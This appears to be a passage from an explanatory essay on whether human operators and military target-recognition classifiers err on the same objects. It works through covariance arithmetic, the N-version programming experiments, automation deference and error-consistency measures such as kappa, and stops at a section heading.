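# Do human operators and target classifiers misidentify the same objects?

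## How targets are nominated and confirmed, and which objects are ambiguous

In aided target recognition, software finds possible military targets in camera, thermal or radar images, and a person decides what each one is and what to do about it. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, distinguishes this from automatic target recognition, in which software decides alone, as in a missile's seeker near the end of its flight. Armies want the aided kind mainly for speed. Ratches cites tests in which people with the software found targets roughly ten times faster than people without it.

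*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes target recognition software as already routine in Ukraine. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

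In systems like these, a classifier, which is a program that assigns labels to images, *nominates* an object by proposing that it is a target of a given kind. A human operator *confirms* the nomination by accepting it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines its categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and counts a weapon as autonomous if it can do both without further human intervention (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A confirming operator therefore changes how the policy categorizes a weapon. Whether the operator also makes the weapon safer depends on whether that person catches the classifier's mistakes or makes the same ones. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting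 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### From image to nomination

A drone's thermal camera passing over a pickup truck parked beside a barn can illustrate the steps Ratches sets out. The software first removes noise, steadies the picture and corrects dead pixels. It then searches for candidate regions, which are patches that stand out from their surroundings, have moved, or match a report from another sensor. The truck's engine is still warm and shows up as a bright patch, so the software marks a region around it. This step, called detection, establishes only that something is there.

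Next it extracts features from the region, such as outline, size and pattern of heat. It compares these with stored models of targets or, if the classifier is a neural network, processes them using patterns learned from labelled pictures. It then outputs a class label. A coarse label might distinguish wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, and finer labels might distinguish a truck from a tank or a T-72 from an M1. The finest labels identify one particular vehicle, such as the one somebody used to plant a bomb. Ratches reported in a 2011 review that performance dropped significantly from detecting an object to recognising or identifying it. The review's assessment of the algorithms is out of date, but it is still reasonable to expect the same order of difficulty, because a finer label needs more detail from the same pixels.

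The classifier gives each label a confidence score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes conventional classifiers as applying a single cutoff to this score. If the truck scores above the cutoff, the software nominates it as a target. If not, the software doesn't report the truck to anyone.

The score can differ from the probability that the label is right, and it is not the probability that the truck is a target. *SAFARI* (2026), a study of a system that inspects dangerous sites autonomously, set its threshold at 0.12 because the detector gave low scores to every class of object. In the examples it shows, even objects in good light and plain view scored below 0.6. The detector still found 14 of the 17 objects laid out for it in three baseline missions, though in one of those missions it also labelled the rubble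 of a collapsed building as a human. An operator who sees a score of 0.55 learns very little from it without knowing what scores that system usually gives that kind of object.

### What reaches the operator

In 2020 the US Army showed reporters a prototype called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS). According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), a rotating infrared sensor on a turret scanned the ground and fed an algorithm, which sent pictures of the threats it detected to a touchscreen. The pictures appeared in a column on the left, and the main part of the screen showed where the gun was pointing. When the gunner touched a picture, the gun swung onto that object and the system recommended ammunition. The gunner could then approve and fire, adjust the settings, or disengage. The whole sequence, from detection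 to trigger, could take seconds.

The gunner in this design judges a picture from the same sensor that fed the algorithm, so both lack whatever the sensor did not record, such as the far side of a truck, the colour of its paint, or the part of a man hidden by a wall. Thermal images are also harder for the gunner to interpret because they have lower resolution than ordinary pictures and, as Ratches points out, do not look like anything human vision is used to.

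Maven gives its operators more information than its computer-vision models use. The models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and people check the labels. The same interface shows a map, the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations, and data feeds, which in one US command came from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. When a vision model labels a truck in a video frame, it uses only that frame. An operator can also consider where the truck came from that morning, whether there is a market on the road, and what radar or an intercepted call adds. Operators can also draw on experience that isn't in any feed, such as having watched farmers load pipes in that district for a month.

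How much of this the operator can use in a given decision depends on the time available and the design of the work, and some designs allow very little. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. It also reports an example, from a Palantir representative, in which the system sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot needs only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. At the September hearing, Mysyshyn complained that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. So when an official says that a human reviews every target, it is useful to ask what information that person had besides the classifier's own picture and label.

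### Two errors, of which confirmation can stop one

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false nomination* is an object the classifier proposes that is not a lawful target, and a *missed target* is a lawful target it does not propose.

The threshold trades missed targets against false alarms. According to Ratches, evaluators measure this trade-off by running the algorithm on images where they know the locations of the real targets, ranking everything it marks from highest to lowest confidence, and plotting true detections against false alarms as they move down the list. A lower threshold accepts more real targets, but also more rocks, sheds and family cars. No setting removes both errors unless the scores separate targets from everything else perfectly, and in cluttered ground scenes they fell far short of that. Ratches writes that false alarms in such scenes could be so frequent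 that the operator would switch the system off.

The operator confirms or rejects the objects that the classifier nominates, so the confirmed objects are always a subset of the nominated ones. The operator can remove false nominations but cannot add targets that the classifier missed, and wrongly rejecting a correct nomination creates a new miss. The *catch rate* is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects, and a *surviving error* is a false nomination that the operator confirms.

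Whatever the software leaves unmarked is likely to stay unexamined, because the software's purpose is to direct people's attention. An operator may be able to find a missed target unaided in a small scene, but mostly will not at the scale at which armies now collect images. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count failing to act because the machine raised no alert among the typical errors of people who over-rely on automation.

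Muric and Minton propose replacing the single cutoff with two thresholds, so that the software accepts objects with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends only those in between to people. Reviewers would then recover some objects that a single cutoff would have dropped. But they would never see a false nomination with a high score, which is surely the kind of error they most need to see in targeting.

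The two errors also differ in whom they harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) observes that a false alarm from software for detecting people on railway tracks may cause only unnecessary braking and a delay. A miss there can kill. With a weapon, a miss can also kill, by leaving an enemy free to fire, but a false alarm that nobody corrects can kill someone the law protects.

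### Three ambiguous objects

Under Rule 1 of the Red Cross's *Customary law rules*, the parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and combatants and may attack only combatants. *Article 52. General protection of civilian objects*, in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks on objects to military objectives. These are objects that by their nature, location, purpose or use contribute effectively to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

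Three kinds of object put this rule under strain, and they recur in what follows.

- **A partly hidden person.** A man stands behind a garden wall. The camera records a head, one shoulder and a dark straight edge that could be a rifle barrel or the top of a gate.
- **A civilian with a tool.** A farmer walks home at dusk with a long-handled hoe on one shoulder. On a thermal screen the farmer is a warm shape with a thin line across it.
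- **A lookalike vehicle.** A builder's flatbed truck carries a bundle of long pipes, propped up at the front end. From above it has the outline of a rocket launcher.

Some of the doubt is about *appearance*, meaning what the object physically is. A better image could settle it, for example if the drone flew to the other side of a wall or a sharper lens showed the blade of a hoe. Classifiers learn to recognize appearance, and evaluators score them on it.

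The remaining doubt is about *status*, meaning whether the law permits an attack on this person or object now. There may be no image that can settle that. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, as reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If a sharper lens shows that the farmer is carrying a rifle after all, he may be carrying it to keep thieves off the sheep, so the label "armed person" would be correct but the nomination could still be false. Vehicles raise the same problem, because the definition of a military objective includes use. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that whether an object is civilian or military depends on its effect on the course of the conflict, so two identical trucks can differ in status if one has shells under its tarpaulin and the other has cement. Ratches already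 listed identifying intent among the most difficult tasks for the technology, since finding a human had once been enough but the soldier now also had to know whether that human was hostile.

A test that scores a classifier against labels such as "truck" or "person with weapon" measures only how well it recognises objects by appearance. A classifier can score 99% on such a test and still nominate many armed shepherds as targets. An operator who looks at the same frame is no better placed than the classifier to judge whether a person or vehicle is civilian or military. To add anything to that judgement, the operator needs information from outside the frame, from the map, the history of the place or other sensors, and this information can also be wrong.

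### The multiplication

People who discuss these systems tend to quote human and machine accuracy separately. General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said in an interview for The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare* that soldiers who recognised close to 70% of threats on flashcards often became gunners, and that the software now recognised over 90%.

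If a classifier and an operator err independently, their error rates can be multiplied. For example, when each errs on 10% of cases, the classifier will wrongly nominate 100 of 1,000 objects that are not lawful targets, and the operator will wrongly accept ten of those, or 1% of the total. Under this assumption, adding an operator of ordinary skill reduces the number of errors tenfold. Formal models of oversight can make a similar assumption. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats human skill and an automated checker as independent sources of evidence and adds their precision together.

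The operator's 10% error rate is an average over all 1,000 objects, but the calculation applies it to the 100 that the classifier has already got wrong. That is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that the operator does no worse on those 100 than on the other 900. They may not be independent, because the same objects may be hard for both, the operator may lean towards the machine's answer, or both may rely on the same wrong record. Research on face recognition gives a reason to doubt independence. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to judge pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without telling them what the algorithms had concluded. The reviewers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that passed only the algorithms' loosest thresholds, but more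 than 20% of those that passed the strictest.

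## Why separate error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The face-matching result suggests that two judges can work separately and still tend to make mistakes on the same cases. An example with two coins is enough to show the arithmetic.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined two similar coins tossed under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives a 0.25 chance of two tails. The real chance is the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, but they share a condition, so a tail on one is slight evidence that the condition is the one that favours tails.

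### The covariance formula

When a classifier and an operator judge the same object, the object is the condition. Let x be a case, meaning an object as it appears on one occasion, including its distance, its lighting and anything covering it. For civilian objects, let m(x) be the probability that the classifier falsely nominates x, and h(x) the probability that the operator would accept x as a target without seeing the classifier's answer. These probabilities are the *difficulty* of the case for the machine and for the person, and they can differ. Let E[m] and E[h] be the averages of m(x) and h(x) over all the civilian objects the system meets, weighted by how often it meets each.

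If the two judge separately, the chance that both get a particular case wrong really is the product m(x)h(x). The joint error rate of the whole system is the average of that product over all cases, E[mh]. People who multiply two headline error rates are computing something else, the product of the averages, E[m]E[h]. The gap between the two is what statisticians call the covariance:

Cov(m,h) = E[(m − E[m])(h − E[h])] = E[mh] − E[m]E[h]

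Rearranging gives the joint error rate:

E[mh] = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m,h)

The covariance is positive when cases that are harder for the classifier tend to be harder for the operator too, and negative when they tend to be easier for the operator. It is zero when the two difficulties have no linear relationship, or when all cases are equally hard for the classifier or for the operator. Here, *shared difficulty* means correlation that arises because the same cases are hard for both, with no communication between them.

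In practice, x has to stand for a class of similar cases, such as flatbed trucks with pipes seen from above at dusk, because a trained classifier normally gives an identical picture the same label every time. The classifier's probability of error, m(x), is then the share of that class that it gets wrong.

### A thousand civilian objects

Suppose a system encounters 1,000 civilian objects, of which 900 are easy for both the operator and the classifier to identify and 100 are hard for both. The farmer with a hoe on a thermal screen might be one of the hard ones. The percentages in the table are made up.

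| Civilian objects | Number | False nominations | Operator alone would accept | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 95 (9.5%) | 20.9 |

Multiplying 5.8% by 9.5% predicts 5.5 surviving errors per 1,000 objects. The true figure is 20.9, almost four times as many, because 5% of the 18 easy false nominations survive (0.9) and 50% of the 40 hard ones do (20).

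An operator who misidentifies 9.5% of all civilian objects rejects only 64% of false nominations, rather than the 90.5% that the overall error rate would suggest. The operator is equally careful in both settings, but false nominations include a larger share of hard cases. Hard cases make up 10% of all civilian objects, 69% of false nominations and 96% of the false nominations that the operator fails to reject.

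With only two classes of objects, easy and hard, the covariance is the share of easy objects times the share of hard ones, times the gap between the classifier's error rates on the two classes, times the same gap for the operator. This gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.38 × 0.45, or about 0.0154, which is 15.4 objects in a thousand. Adding the 5.5 obtained by multiplying the overall error rates gives 20.9. Because the gaps are multiplied, closing either one would remove the covariance. If training reduced the operator's error rate on hard objects to the 5% rate on easy ones, the operator and the classifier would both misidentify only 2.9 objects in a thousand.

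The formula also gives the operator's error rate on false nominations. Dividing the joint error rate by E[m] leaves E[h] + Cov(m,h)/E[m], which here is 9.5% plus 26.5%, or 36%. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the corresponding result for computer programs by noting that someone who sees one program fail on an unknown input learns that the input is probably difficult, and should expect other programs to fail on it too.

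Multiplying error rates can badly underestimate joint failures even when average accuracy is high. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which programs have five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of uses. Multiplying the rates for two such programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%, but the correct figure is 0.37%, over a hundred times higher. The difference arises because nearly all of the errors fall on a few inputs, where a second program usually fails too.

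Covariance can also reduce the number of false nominations that survive the operator's check. Suppose all 58 false nominations had been easy for the operator, whose 9.5% error rate came largely from objects that the classifier never nominates. Then 5% of the 58, or 2.9, would survive, about half the number expected if the errors were independent. An operator with a mediocre overall score can therefore be an excellent check on a particular classifier, if the operator's mistakes are mostly on other objects.

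The separate error rates alone therefore only loosely limit how often both err on the same object. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the limits for AI models that judge the same claims. If two judges err on 10% and 5% of cases, independence implies a joint error rate of 0.5%, but it could be as high as 5%, the error rate of the better judge. By the same reasoning, with the 5.8% and 9.5% in the table, anywhere from none to all of the 58 errors could survive.

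*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) projects that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60% will together miss only 8%. It requires their errors to be weakly correlated, but it gets the 8% by multiplying 20% by 40%, which treats the errors as independent. With the same separate rates, the pair could miss up to 20%, in which case the AI would add nothing. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) acknowledges that such independence assumptions are common in work on human-AI teams, and defends one for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and look like noise. That seems reasonable, but in the table the easy cases account for only 0.9 of the 20.9 surviving errors.

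Independence also greatly reduces the number of tests needed, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) explain for automated driving in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million cases without a single error. If the system errs only when two independent parts both fail, testers need only show that each part errs less than once in a thousand cases, which by their method takes fewer than 4,000 error-free cases per part. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, the classifiers' errors still had a correlation near 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean failing on exactly the same pictures. They used small academic pictures, mostly of handwritten characters, so the figure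 may not apply to drone images. In any case, testers cannot rely on the smaller number of tests until someone has measured the correlation.

### Programs that failed together

The formula comes from an argument about software for aircraft and other critical systems. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers expected this to improve reliability because they multiplied the versions' error rates, which assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

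Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might have written, and defined the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that fail on it. Two teams drawn from the same population face the same difficulties, so m and h become a single function, and the covariance becomes its variance. A variance cannot be negative, so pairs of such programs fail together, on average, at least as often as multiplication predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect of most applications. They also assumed a plausible spread of difficulties, in which a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with the five predicted by multiplication.

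In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared their results with those of a reference program.

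Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so being taught in the same classroom does not explain the shared failures.

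Many of the mistakes involved special cases in the geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every test that the second failed because of this fault, so checking the second against the first would have caught none of those 37 failures.

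Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs from different AI systems and in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

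Using more than one program still reduced failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the 1986 data, the average group of three programs, deciding by majority, was ten times as reliable as the average single program. For the AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues found that majority voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. The operator in the table also helps, by rejecting 37 of the 58 false nominations.

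A person and a neural network differ far more than two students writing Pascal do, so they need not find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance again. This covariance could in theory be negative, in which case the versions would fail together less often than independent ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, states that the covariance cannot be negative if one underlying factor makes cases harder for both judges whenever it increases.

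Distance probably makes both operators and classifiers more likely to err, because a truck further away covers fewer pixels for both. Other influences may affect only one of them. Fatigue in the ninth hour of a shift affects only the operator, while an odd paint scheme might mislead only the classifier. In theory, their errors could be positively or negatively correlated, so we need measurements to determine which influences dominate.

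### When the operator sees the nomination first

The discussion so far assumes that the operator judges each object without seeing the classifier's answer. In practice, the operator sees the classifier's nomination first and may shift their judgement towards it. *Deference* is the resulting correlation between their errors.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how to include the overlap between human and machine errors in the calculation. They studied breast screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They considered only patients who have cancer, so every failure in their model is a missed cancer.

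They began with the procedure that the makers of the software intended, in which the reader examines the X-ray alone and only afterwards looks at the software's marks. For the task of noticing the relevant features, this gives the formula already derived, with the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep the two looks apart, since nothing in a clinic forces them to. They therefore proposed a sequential model, in which the machine goes first and the reader may react to it in any way at all:

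P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms)P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf)P(Mf)

Hf means that the human fails, Mf that the machine fails and Ms that the machine succeeds, and the upright bar means "given that". Because the reader makes the final decision, P(Hf) is also the failure rate of the whole system. For each class of cases x, they defined an index

t(x) = P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms)

which is how much likelier the reader is to fail on such a case when the machine has failed on it. If t(x) is 0, the reader does equally well whatever the machine does. If it is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is.

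They illustrated the model with numbers chosen to be realistic in size, though not to describe any real product. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy, and the machine misses 7% of these. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the machine has marked and 18% of those it has not, a difference (t) of 0.04. The machine misses 41% of the difficult cancers, and the reader misses 40% of the marked ones and 90% of the unmarked ones, so t is 0.5. Altogether, the system misses 18.9% of cancers.

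Making the machine ten times better on the easy cases, which are nine-tenths of the total, would lower the system's failure rate from 0.189 to 0.187. The same improvement on the difficult cases would lower it to 0.171. Even a machine that never missed anything would leave the rate at 0.166, because readers also miss cancers that the machine has marked.

The result also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where one cancer in five is difficult, the same reader and the same machine would fail on 0.235 of cancers. Similarly, a target-recognition figure from a test range is a poor guide to performance in a crowded town unless someone adjusts it for the greater number of hard objects there. Doubling the hard objects in the table to 200 in 1,000 nearly doubles the surviving errors, from 20.9 to 40.8.

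The sequential model becomes simpler when applied to false nominations. When the classifier correctly passes over a civilian object, the operator has nothing to review, so P(Hf|Ms) is zero as long as operators act only on nominations. The index t(x) is then the probability that the operator confirms a false nomination of that class.

Easy cases matter even less here than in the X-ray example. Cutting false nominations of easy objects tenfold, from 18 to 1.8, reduces surviving errors only from 20.9 to 20.1, whereas cutting those of hard objects from 40 to 4 reduces surviving errors to about three. The improvement on easy objects also lowers the catch rate from 64% to 52%, although the operator is exactly as good as before. An official who judged operators by their catch rate would conclude that they had got worse. A similar effect may explain the face-matching result, since a stricter threshold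 removes the obvious false matches and leaves reviewers with the convincing ones.

Adding deference to the table raises the error count further. If seeing the nomination raises the operator's acceptance of hard objects from 50% to 70% and leaves easy objects at 5%, the operator accepts 28 of the 40 hard false nominations. This brings total errors to 28.9 and lowers the catch rate to about 50%. Multiplying the separate error rates predicts only 5.5 of these errors. Shared difficulty adds 15.4, and deference adds another 8.

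Operators may defer to a classifier because they count the same evidence twice, and not only because they are lazy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who does this by treating the AI's opinion as separate evidence when it overlaps with their own. For example, an operator might start out undecided about the flatbed truck, then judge its outline to be four times as likely for a rocket launcher as for a builder's load. The probability of a launcher is then 80%. If the classifier also labels the truck a launcher, and the operator takes this as new evidence of the same strength, they will raise the probability to 94%. But if the classifier relied on the same outline, the probability should have stayed at 80%.

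An operator who distrusts the classifier may instead examine each nomination more closely and reject more of them, including more of the false ones but probably also more lawful targets.

The best measurements so far of how often people and an AI model are wrong about the same items come from a study that did not involve images. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items such as factual claims, possibly deceptive answers and AI agents' plans that might be unsafe. Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and the majority answer of three people working without help was wrong on 37.5%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both would be wrong on 13.0% of the items, but both were wrong on 22.0%.

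Other people judged the items with help from Sonnet, which offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. On the items that Sonnet had got wrong in its own test, the accuracy of the human majority fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet and the human majority were therefore both wrong on about 27.6% of all items. With a different form of help, from Google's Gemini, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini had got wrong, but the overall score would not have revealed this because it rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%.

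Deference is the natural explanation, but Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim to have isolated the effect of the help. They also picked tasks on which models do badly, so their error rates are not typical. The direction still carries over, in that shared difficulty and assistance both push the rate of joint errors above the product of the separate rates.

It is hard to tell deference from shared difficulty in the records of an operational system. Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t(x) may mean only that a class mixes easier cases with harder ones. Suppose the 100 hard objects in the table are two groups of 50. The classifier falsely nominates 80% of the first group and none of the second, and the operator, judging alone, would accept every object in the first group and none in the second. The average rates are still 40% for the classifier and 50%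 for the operator, but the operator would accept all 40 false nominations of hard objects. An investigator reading the logs would see an operator who seems to approve anything, even though the operator never deferred to the classifier.

Separating deference from shared difficulty requires an experiment in which operators judge the same objects with and without the nomination on the screen. Shared difficulty alone can be measured with a different comparison, which Ghanem proposes for software checkers and which would also suit operators. Testers compare the checker's error rate on the machine's own mistakes with its error rate on mistakes planted independently of the machine. Without deference, the operator in the table would have error rates of 36% on the machine's mistakes and 9.5% on the planted ones, a ratio of 3.8. If the errors were independent, the ratio would be 1.

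### One wrong record

The classifier and the operator may also rely on the same wrong information. If a clerk has entered the builder's flatbed in a vehicle database as a rocket launcher, the classifier matches the truck to that entry and nominates it as a target. The operator then checks the same database and finds the truck listed as a launcher. A *shared source* like this is the limiting case of correlated error, because m(x) and h(x) are both 1 however accurate the classifier and operator otherwise are.

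Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 civilian objects have a wrong entry of this kind, and that engineers and instructors have eliminated every other mistake by the classifier and the operator. Each now errs on 1% of objects. Because both rely on the same wrong entries, all 10 errors survive and the catch rate is zero. Multiplying the two error rates would instead give a joint error rate of one in 10,000, or 0.1 surviving errors. The actual joint error rate is at the upper limit in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where one judge's errors include all of the other's. More training cannot lower it. The operator needs information from outside the database, such as a call to someone who has seen the truck.

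Wrong labels in the training data can also lead the classifier and the operator to make the same error. If the people who labelled the training pictures mistook long-handled hoes for rifles, the classifier will learn that mistake, and operators who trained on those pictures may learn it too. A shared image is usually less serious, because an operator who sees only half of a man can notice that something is missing and decline to confirm.

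The software experiments show both patterns. Knight and Leveson concluded that a flaw in the common specification had not caused the shared failures, because an earlier project had already used the document and exposed its ambiguities. Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced most of the shared failures to hard geometry, but some to an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Ghanem points out that checking a program against its specification cannot reveal an error in the specification.

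Ordinary testing may also miss a shared source of error. Knight and Leveson scored their 27 programs against a reference program, and they acknowledged that this could not detect a fault common to all 28, though they thought such a fault very unlikely. The risk is greater when the same military database is the source of the nomination, the operator's check and the evaluation's answer key. If the database lists the builder's truck as a launcher, the evaluators will record both the nomination and the operator's confirmation as correct.

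## Whether people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures

To measure shared difficulty, researchers show a person and a classifier the same pictures, keep each from seeing the other's answers, and mark every answer right or wrong. Each picture then falls into one of four cells. For the 1,000 civilian objects in the earlier example, the counts are:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong | Total |
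|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 867.9 | 74.1 | 942 |
| Classifier wrong | 37.1 | 20.9 | 58 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The catch rate of 64% uses only the second row of the table. Most researchers who compare people with image classifiers reduce the whole table to one number, but they don't all use the same measure.

### From four cells to one number

Let p_m be the machine's error rate (0.058), p_h the human's (0.095), and J the joint error rate (0.0209). The *joint-error ratio* divides J by the rate that independence predicts:

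J / (p_m p_h) = 0.0209 / 0.0055 = 3.8

*Phi* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed after scoring each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. It divides the covariance, J − p_m p_h, by the spread of the two sets of scores:

φ = (J − p_m p_h) / √[p_m(1 − p_m) × p_h(1 − p_h)] = 0.0154 / 0.0685 = 0.22

*Error consistency* is the measure that most studies of people and neural networks report. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check how far two raters agree. Two judges agree on a picture, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that independent judges of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

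κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The operator and the classifier in the table agree on 88.9% of objects, and chance alone would give 85.8%. Kappa is therefore 0.031 / 0.142, or 0.22. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means both fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different ones. Phi and kappa are identical when the two error rates are equal, and they are close here because the rates are fairly close.

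None of these measures depends on which wrong labels were chosen. *Do machines fail like humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) adds one that does, called misclassification agreement, which is kappa calculated on the labels the two judges chose for the pictures both got wrong. Suppose the operator and the classifier both misidentify 20 civilian trucks, each calling ten of them launchers and ten of them tanks, and they choose the same wrong label for 16. They would be expected to match on 10 of the 20 by chance, so misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. This matters for confirmation because someone has a reason to look again when the two wrong labels differ, but not when the classifier and the operator independently label the builder's flatbed a launcher.

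### A low kappa can hide many shared errors

On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.22 looks close to independence, even though the joint-error ratio is 3.8.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in a way that explains this. They imagine a judge who, on each picture, copies another judge's result with some fixed probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two judges have the same accuracy, kappa equals the probability of copying. An operator who works alone doesn't copy anyone, but if the operator and the classifier find the same pictures hard, their right and wrong answers can follow the same pattern as if one had copied the other.

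The catch rate is easy to calculate with the copying model. Suppose the operator and the classifier each err on a share e of civilian objects. When the classifier makes a false nomination, the operator copies the mistake with probability κ and otherwise errs at the usual rate e. The operator's error rate on false nominations is therefore κ + (1 − κ)e. The next table holds κ at 0.2 and varies only e.

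| Error rate of each | Joint errors per 10,000 objects if independent | Joint errors per 10,000 at κ = 0.2 | Joint-error ratio | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 625 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 10% | 100 | 280 | 2.8 | 72% |
| 5% | 25 | 120 | 4.8 | 76% |
| 1% | 1 | 21 | 21 | 79% |

As errors become rare, the catch rate approaches 1 − κ and stops improving. An official who multiplied two error rates of 1% would expect one surviving error in 10,000 objects but get 21, even though kappa is only 0.2, as in the top row. So a low kappa does not show that confirmation is safe, especially when both judges are accurate.

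The reverse can also happen. The rates that Shi and colleagues reported for Sonnet and for unaided people give a kappa of about 0.39, much higher than in the truck example, but a joint-error ratio of only 1.7. Sonnet and the people were each wrong on more than a third of the items, so they would often have been wrong together even if their errors were unrelated.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the two accuracies differ. Klein and colleagues show that it then equals the probability of copying multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. For the 1,000 objects, that factor is 0.77 if the operator copies the classifier, so a kappa of 0.22 corresponds to copying 28% of the time. The mismatch also limits the range of kappa. With error rates of 5.8% and 9.5%, kappa must lie between −0.08 and 0.74, according to the formulas in *Beyond accuracy*. The operator catches every false nomination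 at the lower limit and none at the upper limit. If either judge makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the other does.

The catch rate and the joint-error ratio are therefore more useful than kappa for a decision about confirmation. Kappa is still worth understanding because most published comparisons use it.

### How many pictures a test needs

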